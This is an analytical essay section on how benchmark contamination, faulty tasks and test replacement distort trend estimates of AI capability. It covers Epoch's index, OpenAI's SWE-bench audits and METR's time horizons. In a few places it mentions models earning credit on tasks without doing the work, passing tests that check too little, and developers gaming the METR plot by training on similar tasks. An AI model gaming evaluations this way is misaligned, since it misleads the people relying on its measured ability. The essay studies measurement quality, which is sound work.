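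Contamination can increase a test's weight. If exposure to the test rises steadily with model capability, the scores still fit well but the estimated slope is too steep, and a slope that is 10% too steep gives the test 21% more weight. If only a few developers' models trained on the test, its scores will fit poorly with those models' results on other tests. The fit will then estimate more noise and give the test less weight, which is what an analyst would want.

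Epoch AI's published data for an earlier version of the index, covering 39 benchmarks and 147 models, show how much results on one old test can differ from results on the rest. The table pairs older and newer models that have almost the same index value.

| Index value | Older model | GSM8K | Newer model (all September 2024) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 104 | Falcon-40B (March 2023) | 25% | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 66% |
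| 109 | LLaMA-33B (February 2023) | 44% | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 76% |
| 114 | Falcon-180B (September 2023) | 54% | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 84% |
| 117 | Llama 2 70B (July 2023) | 70% | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 89% |

The newer models lead by 1.2 to 1.8 in log-odds. The largest drops on GSM1k, the rebuilt version of GSM8K, were about 0.4, so leaked questions probably explain only a small part of the lead. Heavy training on mathematics and code is more likely to explain the rest. Release date can't fully explain the lead either, since all four newer models come from one family built for programming. Gemma 7B, released in February 2024, scored 46% on GSM8K with an index value of 111, while LLaMA-65B, which is a year older, scored 54% with an index value of 112.

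The other tests kept the Qwen models' index values down, which is the main advantage of combining many tests. The high GSM8K scores must still have raised those values somewhat, so the true gap at equal ability is probably wider than the table shows.

#### What the fixed scale hides

Because Epoch AI fixes the values of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, the index rises by 20 points between them no matter how much of the improvement came from exposure. If ability and exposure had both grown at constant rates, this rescaling would remove all the bias from the published slope, because each point would stand for less real progress. Epoch AI says the slope means nothing in absolute terms and only changes in it are informative. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* makes a similar point by comparing the index to IQ, where modelling assumptions determine the size of the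 intervals.

Exposure can still distort the changes. The frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year is 2.3 times the 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. If exposure had added one point a year to both, the true ratio would be 13 to 5, or 2.6.

### Weights that fall with age

Ho and colleagues suggest that users give more weight to the benchmarks they trust. One simple way is to halve a test's weight at a fixed interval. With a half-life of two years, GSM8K would now count for about a sixth as much as a new test. An analyst needs only the tests' publication dates and a half-life, but no study has measured what the half-life should be.

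The discount also applies to early models, for which the test was new. GPT-3 could not have trained on GSM8K, yet its score would lose five-sixths of its weight. A better rule would base the discount on the time between a test's publication and each model's training cutoff, so that GPT-3's score kept its full weight and only later models' scores lost some. This rule requires every model's training cutoff, which many developers don't state. It would also give less weight to the scores that link old models to new ones, which are mostly newer models' scores on older tests.

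In the three-model example, one model trained on old test A, and its inflated estimate carried over to another model through fresh test B. Giving A less weight would not fix this, because the four scores fit the four unknown quantities exactly and the estimates are the same for any weight above zero. At zero, model 1 has no usable score and drops out. A lower weight helps only when extra scores link the models. If model 1 also takes test B, cutting A's weight to a quarter reduces the measured growth from 2.1 units to 2.04, compared with a true value of 2.

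A discount also gives more influence to the newest tests. Ho and colleagues think their fit overestimates the difficulty of these tests, because few models have done well on them and most scores lie on the flat part of the curve. Overestimating a test's difficulty also overestimates the capability of models that do well on it. An age discount could therefore replace one upward bias at the recent end of the trend with another.

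Age is also a poor stand-in for exposure. A discount based on dates would lower the HumanEval scores of Baidu's and DeepSeek's recent base models almost equally, although Baidu's could reproduce nearly the whole test and DeepSeek's very little of it.

The estimated pace of progress depends on the early data. When Ho and colleagues added about 100 results from before 2023, it fell from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year (95% interval 0.37 to 0.46). They had left these results out of the main analysis because so few models from those years had scores on enough tests. Progress may have been slower in those years, so the lower figure isn't a correction for exposure. But the difference of 0.13 is larger than the 0.05 or 0.1 units a year that growing exposure might plausibly add. An age discount that gave the early data less weight could therefore easily change the slope for reasons unrelated to contamination.

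### Adding exposure to the model

Analysts can address exposure more directly by estimating the exposure term E along with capability and difficulty. Release dates alone can't separate exposure from capability, so the analyst needs another measure of exposure, such as the gap between scores on original and rebuilt questions, for models throughout the period. Such measurements exist for only a few tests, and most of the measurements stop in 2024.

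Even without the extra term, the data are sparse. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, replaces the single capability with four skills and includes groups of humans among the test-takers. Only 6% of its table of test-takers and benchmarks is filled, with about six scores per test-taker. When the researchers fitted the model without further assumptions, repeated runs gave different skills, so they had to assume that human experts are at least as good as non-experts at every skill and that each new release in a model family tends to improve on the one before. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and some older models differently.

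The assumption about new releases would be risky in a model with an exposure term, because it would favour attributing a rise in scores to ability and only the remainder to exposure. Assuming that exposure grows every year would shift the estimate the other way. With so few scores, the estimate would mostly reflect whichever assumption was stronger.

The exposure term still helps show how uncertain the trend is. Suppose an analyst judges that exposure has added 0.05 units a year, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Subtracting this from the trend of 0.55 that Ho and colleagues estimated lowers the central figure to 0.50 and widens the 95% interval by about a third, to roughly 0.35 to 0.65. The analyst's estimate is still a guess, but readers can see it and replace it with their own.

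The four-skill model also suggests handling old tests by giving them a skill of their own, which limits how much they affect estimates of the other three. The researchers call this skill Legacy QA, and it consists mainly of older question-answering tests such as OpenBookQA and ARC. The eight tests that define it most purely were last run on models from mid-2024 or earlier, most of which already scored around 90%. Estimates of this skill for newer models rely on the assumption about model families, so the researchers leave it out of their forecasts. The separate skill doesn't show that the old tests leaked, because models may also differ in how well they recall facts, and the fit can't distinguish that from exposure to the tests.

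### Refitting with a test left out

A leave-one-out check removes one test, refits the whole statistical model and compares the results. Outsiders can run it because it needs only the scores, and Epoch AI's *Overview* links to public code for the index. The table applies the check to the three-model example, in which true ability grows by 1.0 unit each year. Each cell gives the measured growth in the first year and then in the second. A dash means a model needed for that year's comparison has lost its only score.

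| Scores available | All tests | Without test A | Without test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original four scores | 1.4, then 1.0 | –, then 1.0 | 1.4, then – |
| Model 1 also takes B | 1.2, then 0.9 | 1.0, then 1.0 | 1.4, then – |
| Model 1 also takes B, and exposure grows on B too | 1.4, then 1.4 | 1.4, then 1.4 | 1.4, then – |

With the original four scores, removing test A lowers the average growth from 1.2 units a year to 1.0, but only because the refit loses the first year. The drop does not show that A is the leaked test. The refits match the full fit exactly on every comparison that remains. The scores would look the same if no model had trained on A and progress had really slowed.

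The check works better when model 1 takes both tests. Models 1 and 2 are then 1.4 units apart on A and 1.0 apart on B, and removing A gives the correct growth in both years. But the analyst still needs other evidence, such as a search of training data, to tell which test is wrong, because the numbers could be the same if A were sound and B used a format that model 2 handled badly.

The last row shows a case the check can't detect. Exposure gives model 2 an advantage of 0.4 units on B and model 3 an advantage of 0.8. Both tests now overstate growth by 40%, so removing A doesn't change the measured growth.

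When Ho and colleagues dropped random sets of benchmarks, the slopes were mostly between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year. That range is wide enough to hide a sizeable effect from a single test, and random selection rarely removes all the old tests together. A more useful check for exposure would drop every test published before a certain date and compare the slopes for the same models with and without those tests. Keeping the models fixed matters because removing tests can leave some models with too few scores, or change which models set records and therefore the frontier line.

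The check can also fail when tests are related. The current index has four FrontierMath entries, covering an old and a new version of each of two problem sets. Removing one entry leaves the other three, along with any exposure they share. Ho and colleagues mention a similar weakness in the weighting, where splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double its influence.

The results also depend on which parameters the analyst re-estimates. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate index values for mathematics and software engineering. Epoch AI keeps each test's difficulty and slope from the full index and re-estimates only the models' capabilities, using the tests in each field. It then scales the results to rise at the same overall pace as the full index, and warns that they can't show long-term trends within a field.

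The same method would fail as a check for exposure. In the three-model example, the full fit puts test B's difficulty at 2.4 instead of 2. If an analyst dropped test A but kept that figure, models 2 and 3 would again come out at 1.4 and 2.4 on B's scores alone, because A's error would remain in B's difficulty. A leave-one-out check has to re-estimate the difficulties and slopes too.

### Flags on doubtful scores

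Some leaderboards keep scores unchanged but flag those that readers should treat with caution. MathArena, for example, puts a warning beside models released after a contest. Rules like this need only dates or a record of who has seen the test.

*SWE-rebench* (2025) describes a system that automatically collects programming tasks from GitHub. Each task begins with an issue, which is a bug report or a request for a change. The SWE-rebench team runs every model itself, five times, with the same prompts and the same simple agent software. The team marks an evaluation as potentially contaminated if it includes issues created before the model's release date.

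Like MathArena's rule, SWE-rebench's is cautious because it uses release dates instead of training cutoffs. But a score gets the same mark whether one issue or every issue is older than the model, so the mark doesn't show how much the score might be inflated. Comparing scores on SWE-rebench and SWE-bench Verified doesn't show this either, because the tasks differ in quality. People checked that the Verified tasks were solvable, while SWE-rebench collects its tasks automatically, and some may be poorly described or impossible. Its team expects lower scores for that reason alone.

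Scale AI has a stricter rule for its private tests, because it has to send the questions to a developer's servers to run them. According to *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024), a model can by default appear on a leaderboard only if none of its developer's models has received the questions before. Scale AI allows exceptions, such as for major launches where it considers the risk of overfitting low, and shows those models in grey with a note about the risk.

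This is sensible for ranking models at one moment, but it makes it hard to draw a trend. Each developer gets one clean appearance per set of questions, so comparing a company's successive models on the same set requires grey entries. Scale AI planned to refresh its leaderboards several times a year, but results on different questions are comparable only if some models have been tested on both sets.

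Removing flagged scores can also bias a trend. On SWE-rebench, a new model postdates all the existing tasks, so its evaluation is flagged until the team has collected enough later tasks. Scale AI's leaderboards make flagged exceptions for major launches, the models most likely to set records. Both sets of flags fall mainly on the recent, high-scoring models that determine where a frontier line ends. An analyst who deletes them may get a flatter line even if none of those models had any advantage. It is safer to fit the line with and without the flagged scores and report both slopes.

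### A second score on cleaner items

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every published score should come with an audit trail, not just a flag or a footnote. The audit trail would describe how people reviewed the test, what they removed, any requirements that are graded but not stated in the task, and the steps taken to limit leakage. If part of the test is cleaner than the rest, it would also give a separate score for that part.

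His case rests largely on what developers already know. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5, it put an asterisk on the model's score for SWE-Bench Pro, another set of programming tasks, because "labs have noted evidence of memorization". Anthropic said in a footnote to its release of Claude Opus 4.7 that its memorisation checks flagged some problems in three versions of SWE-bench. Developers who can identify suspect problems could also report the score without them. Ganhotra would apply the same standard to companies' internal tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on one such test, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but did not disclose its contents.

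A second score is more useful for a trend than a flag because it can show the size of the effect. If newer models improve faster on the whole test than on its clean part, the difference estimates how much growing exposure has added. The clean part has to be the same for every model. If each developer removed only the problems that its own model had memorised, models would be tested on different questions, and a rise in scores could reflect easier ones. Counting memorised problems as wrong, as the Anti-Hack score does, would be even worse.

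Clean subsets are often small, so gains measured on them are imprecise. Suppose a test has 100 clean tasks, of which an older model solves 50 and a newer one solves 64. The gain of 14 points has a standard error of about 7 points if the two results are independent, or somewhat less because both models attempted the same tasks. If the gain on the whole test was 20 points, the 6-point difference between the two gains could easily be due to chance.

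The clean items may also differ from the others in ways other than exposure. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study in which Riddell, Ni and Cohan sorted problems from HumanEval and MBPP by their similarity to training data. Models did better on the most similar problems than on the least similar, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. But problems that resemble a lot of existing code are often standard exercises, which would be easier even for a model that had never seen them. A difference-in-differences comparison of older and newer models would largely correct for this difference in difficulty.

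An audit can also go out of date. A problem that no model had memorised in 2024 may have spread across the web by 2026, so someone has to repeat the checks for each new model. Outsiders can use an audit only if the published results label the individual problems. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken, but it didn't publish which ones. Unless other researchers audit the tasks themselves, they can't rescore older models on the remaining 70%, so they have to keep the whole test in the trend or drop it.

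## Dropping and replacing old tests

OpenAI has dropped two programming benchmarks since the start of 2026, first SWE-bench Verified and then the replacement it had recommended. Its published explanations show how contamination and faulty items can both affect a single score.

### SWE-bench Verified

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on a reported problem that a programmer later fixed. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, writes its own fix, and succeeds if the code then passes tests that the model can't see. Many tasks turned out to be unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them. In August 2024 it published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that had passed the review.

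OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 23, 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the test. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks had caused the slowdown.

It audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or about 82 tasks:

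- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the hidden tests required details that a correct fix doesn't need. One task's tests load a function named `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentions, so a working fix that uses another name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. In one case the original programmer had fixed three problems at once, and the description covers only one of them.
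- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every sound task and no faulty one would score about 84%, so the best models were already close to that limit. Scores would have risen more slowly even if the models' ability had kept growing at the same rate.

#### Where exposure meets a faulty test

Faults like these lower scores and exposure raises them, but both can affect the same task. A model that has memorized the original fix may supply the unstated detail that the hidden tests require. OpenAI began to suspect this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible.

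One of those tasks comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The task's tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the correct fact that Django added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. This was in Django's public release notes, so the model could have learned it without seeing the benchmark. Angulo and colleagues would call this derivative contamination. A programmer who knew Django well might have remembered the same thing, but it is still knowledge from after the date at which the task is set.

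OpenAI then looked for exposure to the benchmark by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had each task's description, hidden tests and original fix, and had up to 15 turns to try different ways of getting the other model to recall them. Another model rated how much task-specific information each answer revealed. In the strongest cases, a further check confirmed that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much to the other model.

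All three models recalled details of some tasks, but some of the published examples are stronger evidence of contamination than others. Gemini produced much of a task's description and the exact code change from only the task's ID number. GPT-5.2 wrote the central lines of a fix from part of the task's description, though a good programmer might have guessed some of them. Claude quoted a code comment word for word, but the comment was there before the fix and any model taking the test can read it, so this example shows exposure to the project more than to the solution.

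OpenAI concludes that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to it during training. The probe alone can't establish this, because OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model recalled and tested no older models for comparison. It also doesn't give separate success rates for recalled and unrecalled tasks, which would show how much recall helped.

A better argument is that as models run out of sound tasks to solve, more of any further gain has to come from the faulty ones, where exposure is especially useful. Suppose an older model solves 370 of the 418 sound tasks and none of the faulty ones, while a newer model solves 374 sound tasks and 31 faulty ones. The score rises from 74% to 81%, but less than one percentage point of the increase comes from sound tasks.

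The 31 near-impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the 6.0 points by which the best score rose in those six months. Exposure may not have caused the whole rise, because earlier models may have solved some of the same tasks and a model can sometimes guess the name that a test expects. OpenAI's conclusion is plausible for the last few points, but there is much less evidence that it applies to the test's first year, when models still had many sound tasks left to solve.

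### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers report SWE-Bench Pro instead. It had also run its memory probe on that test and found fewer and milder cases. No model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

The new test didn't last long. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models' score on the test's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That is an increase of 2.6 in log-odds, compared with about 0.4 for the clearest effects of exposure at a training cutoff and 0.8 for the advantage of newer base models on GSM8K. Leaked solutions are therefore unlikely to explain most of the rise, though practice on similar tasks could explain more of it.

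OpenAI audited this test as well. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, which were then reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents that could run the code examined the tasks and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the test). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, and 249 were judged broken (34.1%). OpenAI put the true figure at about 30% and stopped recommending the test in July 2026 because of the broken tasks, not contamination.

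Some of the faults can raise scores. OpenAI found tests that are too strict and descriptions that omit requirements or mislead, but it also found tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix passes. The engineers named insufficient checking as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents named it in 4.1%.

The top score of 80.3% implies that the best model passed many broken tasks. It solved 587 tasks, but the agents judged only 531 to be sound, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, it passed at least 105. Tests that check too little could account for about 30 of the 56, or 69 of the 105. The other broken tasks it passed, at least 26 by the agents' count or 36 by the engineers', had some other fault. The model may have guessed or remembered the missing requirement, or the reviewers may have called some tasks broken that were only difficult. The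 audit doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Replacing SWE-bench Verified seems to have reduced exposure, at least at first, but it didn't solve the problem of faulty tasks. SWE-bench Verified and its replacement both draw their tasks automatically from the history of software projects. Programmers wrote the task descriptions and tests for colleagues who could ask questions, so the descriptions often leave out things the tests check. Any successor built the same way is likely to have the same weakness. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tests for measuring models, which costs more and takes longer.

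The successor's short life is itself a problem for measuring trends. Eight months of scores cover only a short part of the trend line, and the analyst then has to connect that part to scores from another test.

### Exposure in METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons are less dependent on links between tests. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, paid skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and recorded how long they took. For each AI model they then fitted this equation:

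chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. The equation resembles the one for a stitched index, with log h as capability and log t as difficulty. But difficulty is based on how long people take, so a model that has memorised one task can't make another task look harder than it is. Exposure to the tasks can still lengthen a model's own horizon.

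#### How many tasks have public solutions

Of the original suite's 170 tasks, 97 came from HCAST, METR's collection of software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours. Another 66 were much shorter, and seven were research tasks of about eight hours each. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin notes that about 34% of all HCAST tasks have public solutions, by METR's own account. He argues that models have almost certainly trained on those solutions, so success may not reflect growing ability.

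METR used only part of HCAST in its time horizon suite, so Witkin tried to work out how many HCAST tasks the suite included. He could identify 35 of the 46 groups of related tasks. Eleven had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. He concludes that almost two-thirds of the HCAST tasks in the suite carry some risk of contamination. Those 21 groups are 60% of the ones he identified, but groups differ in size, so the share of tasks could be higher or lower.

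Witkin also assumes that a public solution has entered the training data and helps the model. The recall tests on base models show that how true this is varies greatly between developers, even for a test as widely copied as HumanEval.

METR didn't respond to Witkin before publication, but METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) contains a partial answer. It reports that about 15% of the suite is public and that models typically perform similarly on the public and private tasks. The 15% and 34% figures may count different things, because a task that METR never published can still have a solution online. Similar performance is reassuring about the level of the time horizons, but to give the same reassurance about their slope, METR would need to show that the performance gap between public and private tasks hasn't grown from older models to newer ones.

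A rough calculation suggests that the effect on the trend is small. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon for 80% success is about a fifth of the horizon for 50% success, which implies a β of about 0.86 with natural logarithms. If exposure raises a model's success from 50% to 70% on 15% of the tasks near its horizon, its average success on all tasks near its horizon rises to 53%, and its measured horizon grows by about 15%. If a third of the tasks were exposed, the horizon would grow by about 37%.

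Even the larger figure is less than half a doubling. If that advantage had built up over two years in which the measured horizon doubled every 131 days, the true doubling time would be about 143 days. With 15% of the tasks exposed, it would be about 136 days.

*How to game the METR plot* shows that a developer could lengthen its model's horizon without training on any of METR's items. HCAST's makers published a description of every task, and the few tasks in the range of two to four hours included many cybersecurity contests, so a developer could train on such contests. This would be training on the test task, and it could affect private tasks as much as public ones. The essay doesn't show that any developer has done this.

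#### The faster trend on SWE-bench Verified

Kwa and colleagues also calculated time horizons from published scores on SWE-bench Verified, using engineers' estimates of how long each task would take. The horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks. Faster growth in exposure to the public test would produce this kind of difference.

Another explanation they offer is that the engineers estimated how long tasks would take someone who already knew the code, while METR's times come from contractors who didn't. The estimates were especially low for the easiest tasks. Weaker models mostly solve easy tasks, so their time horizons came out too short, which made later progress look faster.

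The size of the difference also suggests that exposure wasn't the main cause. A doubling time of 70 days gives 5.2 doublings a year, and 143 days gives 2.6. If success falls with task length as it does on METR's suite, exposure would have had to raise the log-odds of success by about 1.6 within a year to explain the whole gap. That is twice the advantage that newer base models had on GSM8K. A smaller contribution is quite possible, since OpenAI later found that models had memorized parts of this test.

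METR also tested models on a small set of problems from its own private code, which the models could not have trained on. The models did about as well as their time horizons predicted when METR measured each problem's length by contractors' times. Maintainers who knew the code were 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors, and the models did worse than predicted when METR used the maintainers' times. Performance didn't drop sharply on these unseen problems, but the set was too small to rule out a modest effect of exposure.

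### How new tasks changed METR's trend

In January 2026 METR revised the suite, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and changing 53 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The added tasks had since passed METR's quality checks, and METR wanted more long tasks because the best models could already do most of the suite. It mostly removed or changed tasks that had confusing descriptions, had scoring errors, or let a model earn credit without doing the work. Contamination was not among its reasons for the revision.

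All 73 new tasks came from HCAST, so the revision didn't add a new source. The new suite may contain as many public solutions as the old one.

| | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Doubling time, models since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days (old results for the earliest models) |
| Doubling time, models since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
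| Doubling time, models since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |
| Horizon of GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Horizon of GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell by 34 days, or about a fifth, so the number of doublings per year rose by 26%. The measured distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5 grew from 4.7 doublings to 5.9, although neither model had changed. The 34-day fall is nearly three times as large as the 12 days in the more pessimistic exposure example.

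METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, so the two trends are also based on somewhat different sets of models. METR switched testing software at the same time, but it ran five models on the old tasks with both programs and concluded that the software explained little of the change.

METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. If those estimates are too high, the newest models' horizons are too long and the trend is too steep. The first suite had fewer long tasks, but METR had measured human times for six of them.

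The time a task takes humans may also be an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that 2-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Under Time Horizon 1.1, GPT-4o had a horizon of about 5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the following year, had one of about an hour. Some of the fast growth around 2024 may have come from models crossing this range rather than from contamination.

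As the models approached the limit of the suite, the results also became more sensitive to the analysis. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how its fit penalised extreme values, which shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older ones less. This change was about as large as the effect of exposure on 15% of the tasks in the calculation above. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

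METR replaced tasks again in November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that are more open-ended and tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite. This suggests that saturation was again the main reason for the change.

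The new doubling time is about 110 days, between the Time Horizon 1.1 figures of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Because both the tasks and the models have changed, the comparison can't show whether progress has sped up or slowed down.

Some of the open-ended tasks have no answer key for a model to memorise. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Such tasks should be harder to contaminate, but their results depend on human judgement and are hard to plot on the same trend line as pass rates.

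### Replacing questions gradually or all at once

METR has human completion times for each task, so it can replace tasks without relying on models that took both the old and new versions of the test. Most benchmarks have no such independent measure of difficulty, so how their makers replace questions matters more.

LiveBench, a general test of language models launched in 2024, replaces some of its questions at a time and takes many of the new ones from recent sources. Gradual replacement can stop exposure from growing, though it doesn't remove it. If a test replaces the oldest quarter of its questions every three months, the four quarters are 0, 3, 6 and 9 months old just after each change, and the average age is four and a half months. The questions used to test a model in 2026 are then about as old as those used in 2024 were at the time. If exposure depends mainly on a question's age, it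 stays about the same and doesn't change the slope of the trend line.

But new questions may be harder than the old ones. LiveBench adds harder tasks as models improve, so a model that scores 60% today may be better than one that scored 60% two years ago. A line through the best score from each edition would therefore understate progress. A fair comparison requires running both models on the same edition. The newer model will have had more exposure to the questions in an old edition, while using a new edition requires access to the older model.

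Hugging Face instead replaced every test on its Open LLM Leaderboard in June 2024. The first version used ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA, WinoGrande and GSM8K. The second used MMLU-Pro, GPQA, MuSR, the hardest part of MATH, BIG-Bench Hard (a set of difficult reasoning tasks), and IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions. The leaderboard covered models that anyone can download, so Hugging Face could run older ones on the new tests. Rerunning older models is the cleanest way to restart a trend, but it isn't possible for closed models that their developers have retired.

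Tests added to a leaderboard may have been published years earlier. MATH dates from 2021 and BIG-Bench Hard from 2022, so many of the models on the leaderboard's second version could have trained on both. MMLU-Pro reuses older questions. Replacing tests also did little to address training on the test task, which explained newer models' advantage on GPQA and MuSR in experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues.

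Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, publishes the Intelligence Index, an average of several benchmarks, and changes the mix in numbered versions. Version 4.0, released in January 2026, dropped MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench and added newer tests. If a simple average of ten tests replaces three on which a model scores 90% with three on which it scores 20%, the model's average falls by 21 points even though the model hasn't changed. Scores from different versions therefore can't be plotted as one trend unless the company recalculates them all with the same tests.

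### Joining the old series to the new one

After replacing a test, an analyst can start a new trend line or join the old and new series. A new line avoids any error from joining them but discards the early years, and a short series gives an imprecise slope. On METR's old suite, the doubling time was 109 days for models since 2024 and 196 days for the whole period, so the choice of starting date matters more than most corrections for exposure.

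Joining the series requires models scored on both tests. The analyst shifts the new series until those models have the same average ability on each test. If individual models typically do 0.3 units better or worse on one test than on the other, using only one shared model gives an error of about 0.3 units, more than half a year of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated. With nine shared models, the error falls to about 0.1 units if their differences are independent. Models from the same developer often share strengths and weaknesses, so using nine of them may reduce the error by less.

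If the shared models were exposed to the old test, the effect of that exposure carries over into the new series. An analyst could avoid this by joining the tests only through models whose training cutoffs came before the old test's publication, but those are usually the weakest models and may solve almost nothing on the harder replacement. On a test with 100 tasks and α = 1, the ability estimate for a model that solves half of them has a standard error of 0.2 units. A model three units below the test's difficulty solves about five tasks, and its standard error is about 0.5. The shared models that join the tests most precisely are therefore often the ones with the most exposure to the old test.

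METR faced a version of this problem with the earliest models it tested, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It couldn't easily run them with the new software, so it kept their old horizons and fitted one trend line to the old and new results. The long-run doubling time barely changed, but this doesn't show that the new tasks give the same long-run trend. Both GPT-4 versions had much shorter horizons on the new suite, and if the horizons of the three earliest models had also been shorter, the line would have been steeper.

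Two of those early points already come from substitute models. OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so Kwa and colleagues tested the closest models still available and plotted the results at the originals' release dates. OpenAI describes the substitutes as equivalent in performance, but if their training data was newer, it may have included test material that the originals' data lacked. That would raise the early part of the trend line and make progress look slower.

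Running the old and new tests side by side for a while makes a break easier to measure. METR still displays both series of time horizons and publishes the underlying data, so readers can see how much each model's estimate changed. An analyst who wants only the rate of progress can fit a separate line to each series and compare the slopes over the years they share. Exposure can still bias each slope, but errors in one test don't affect the slope of the other.
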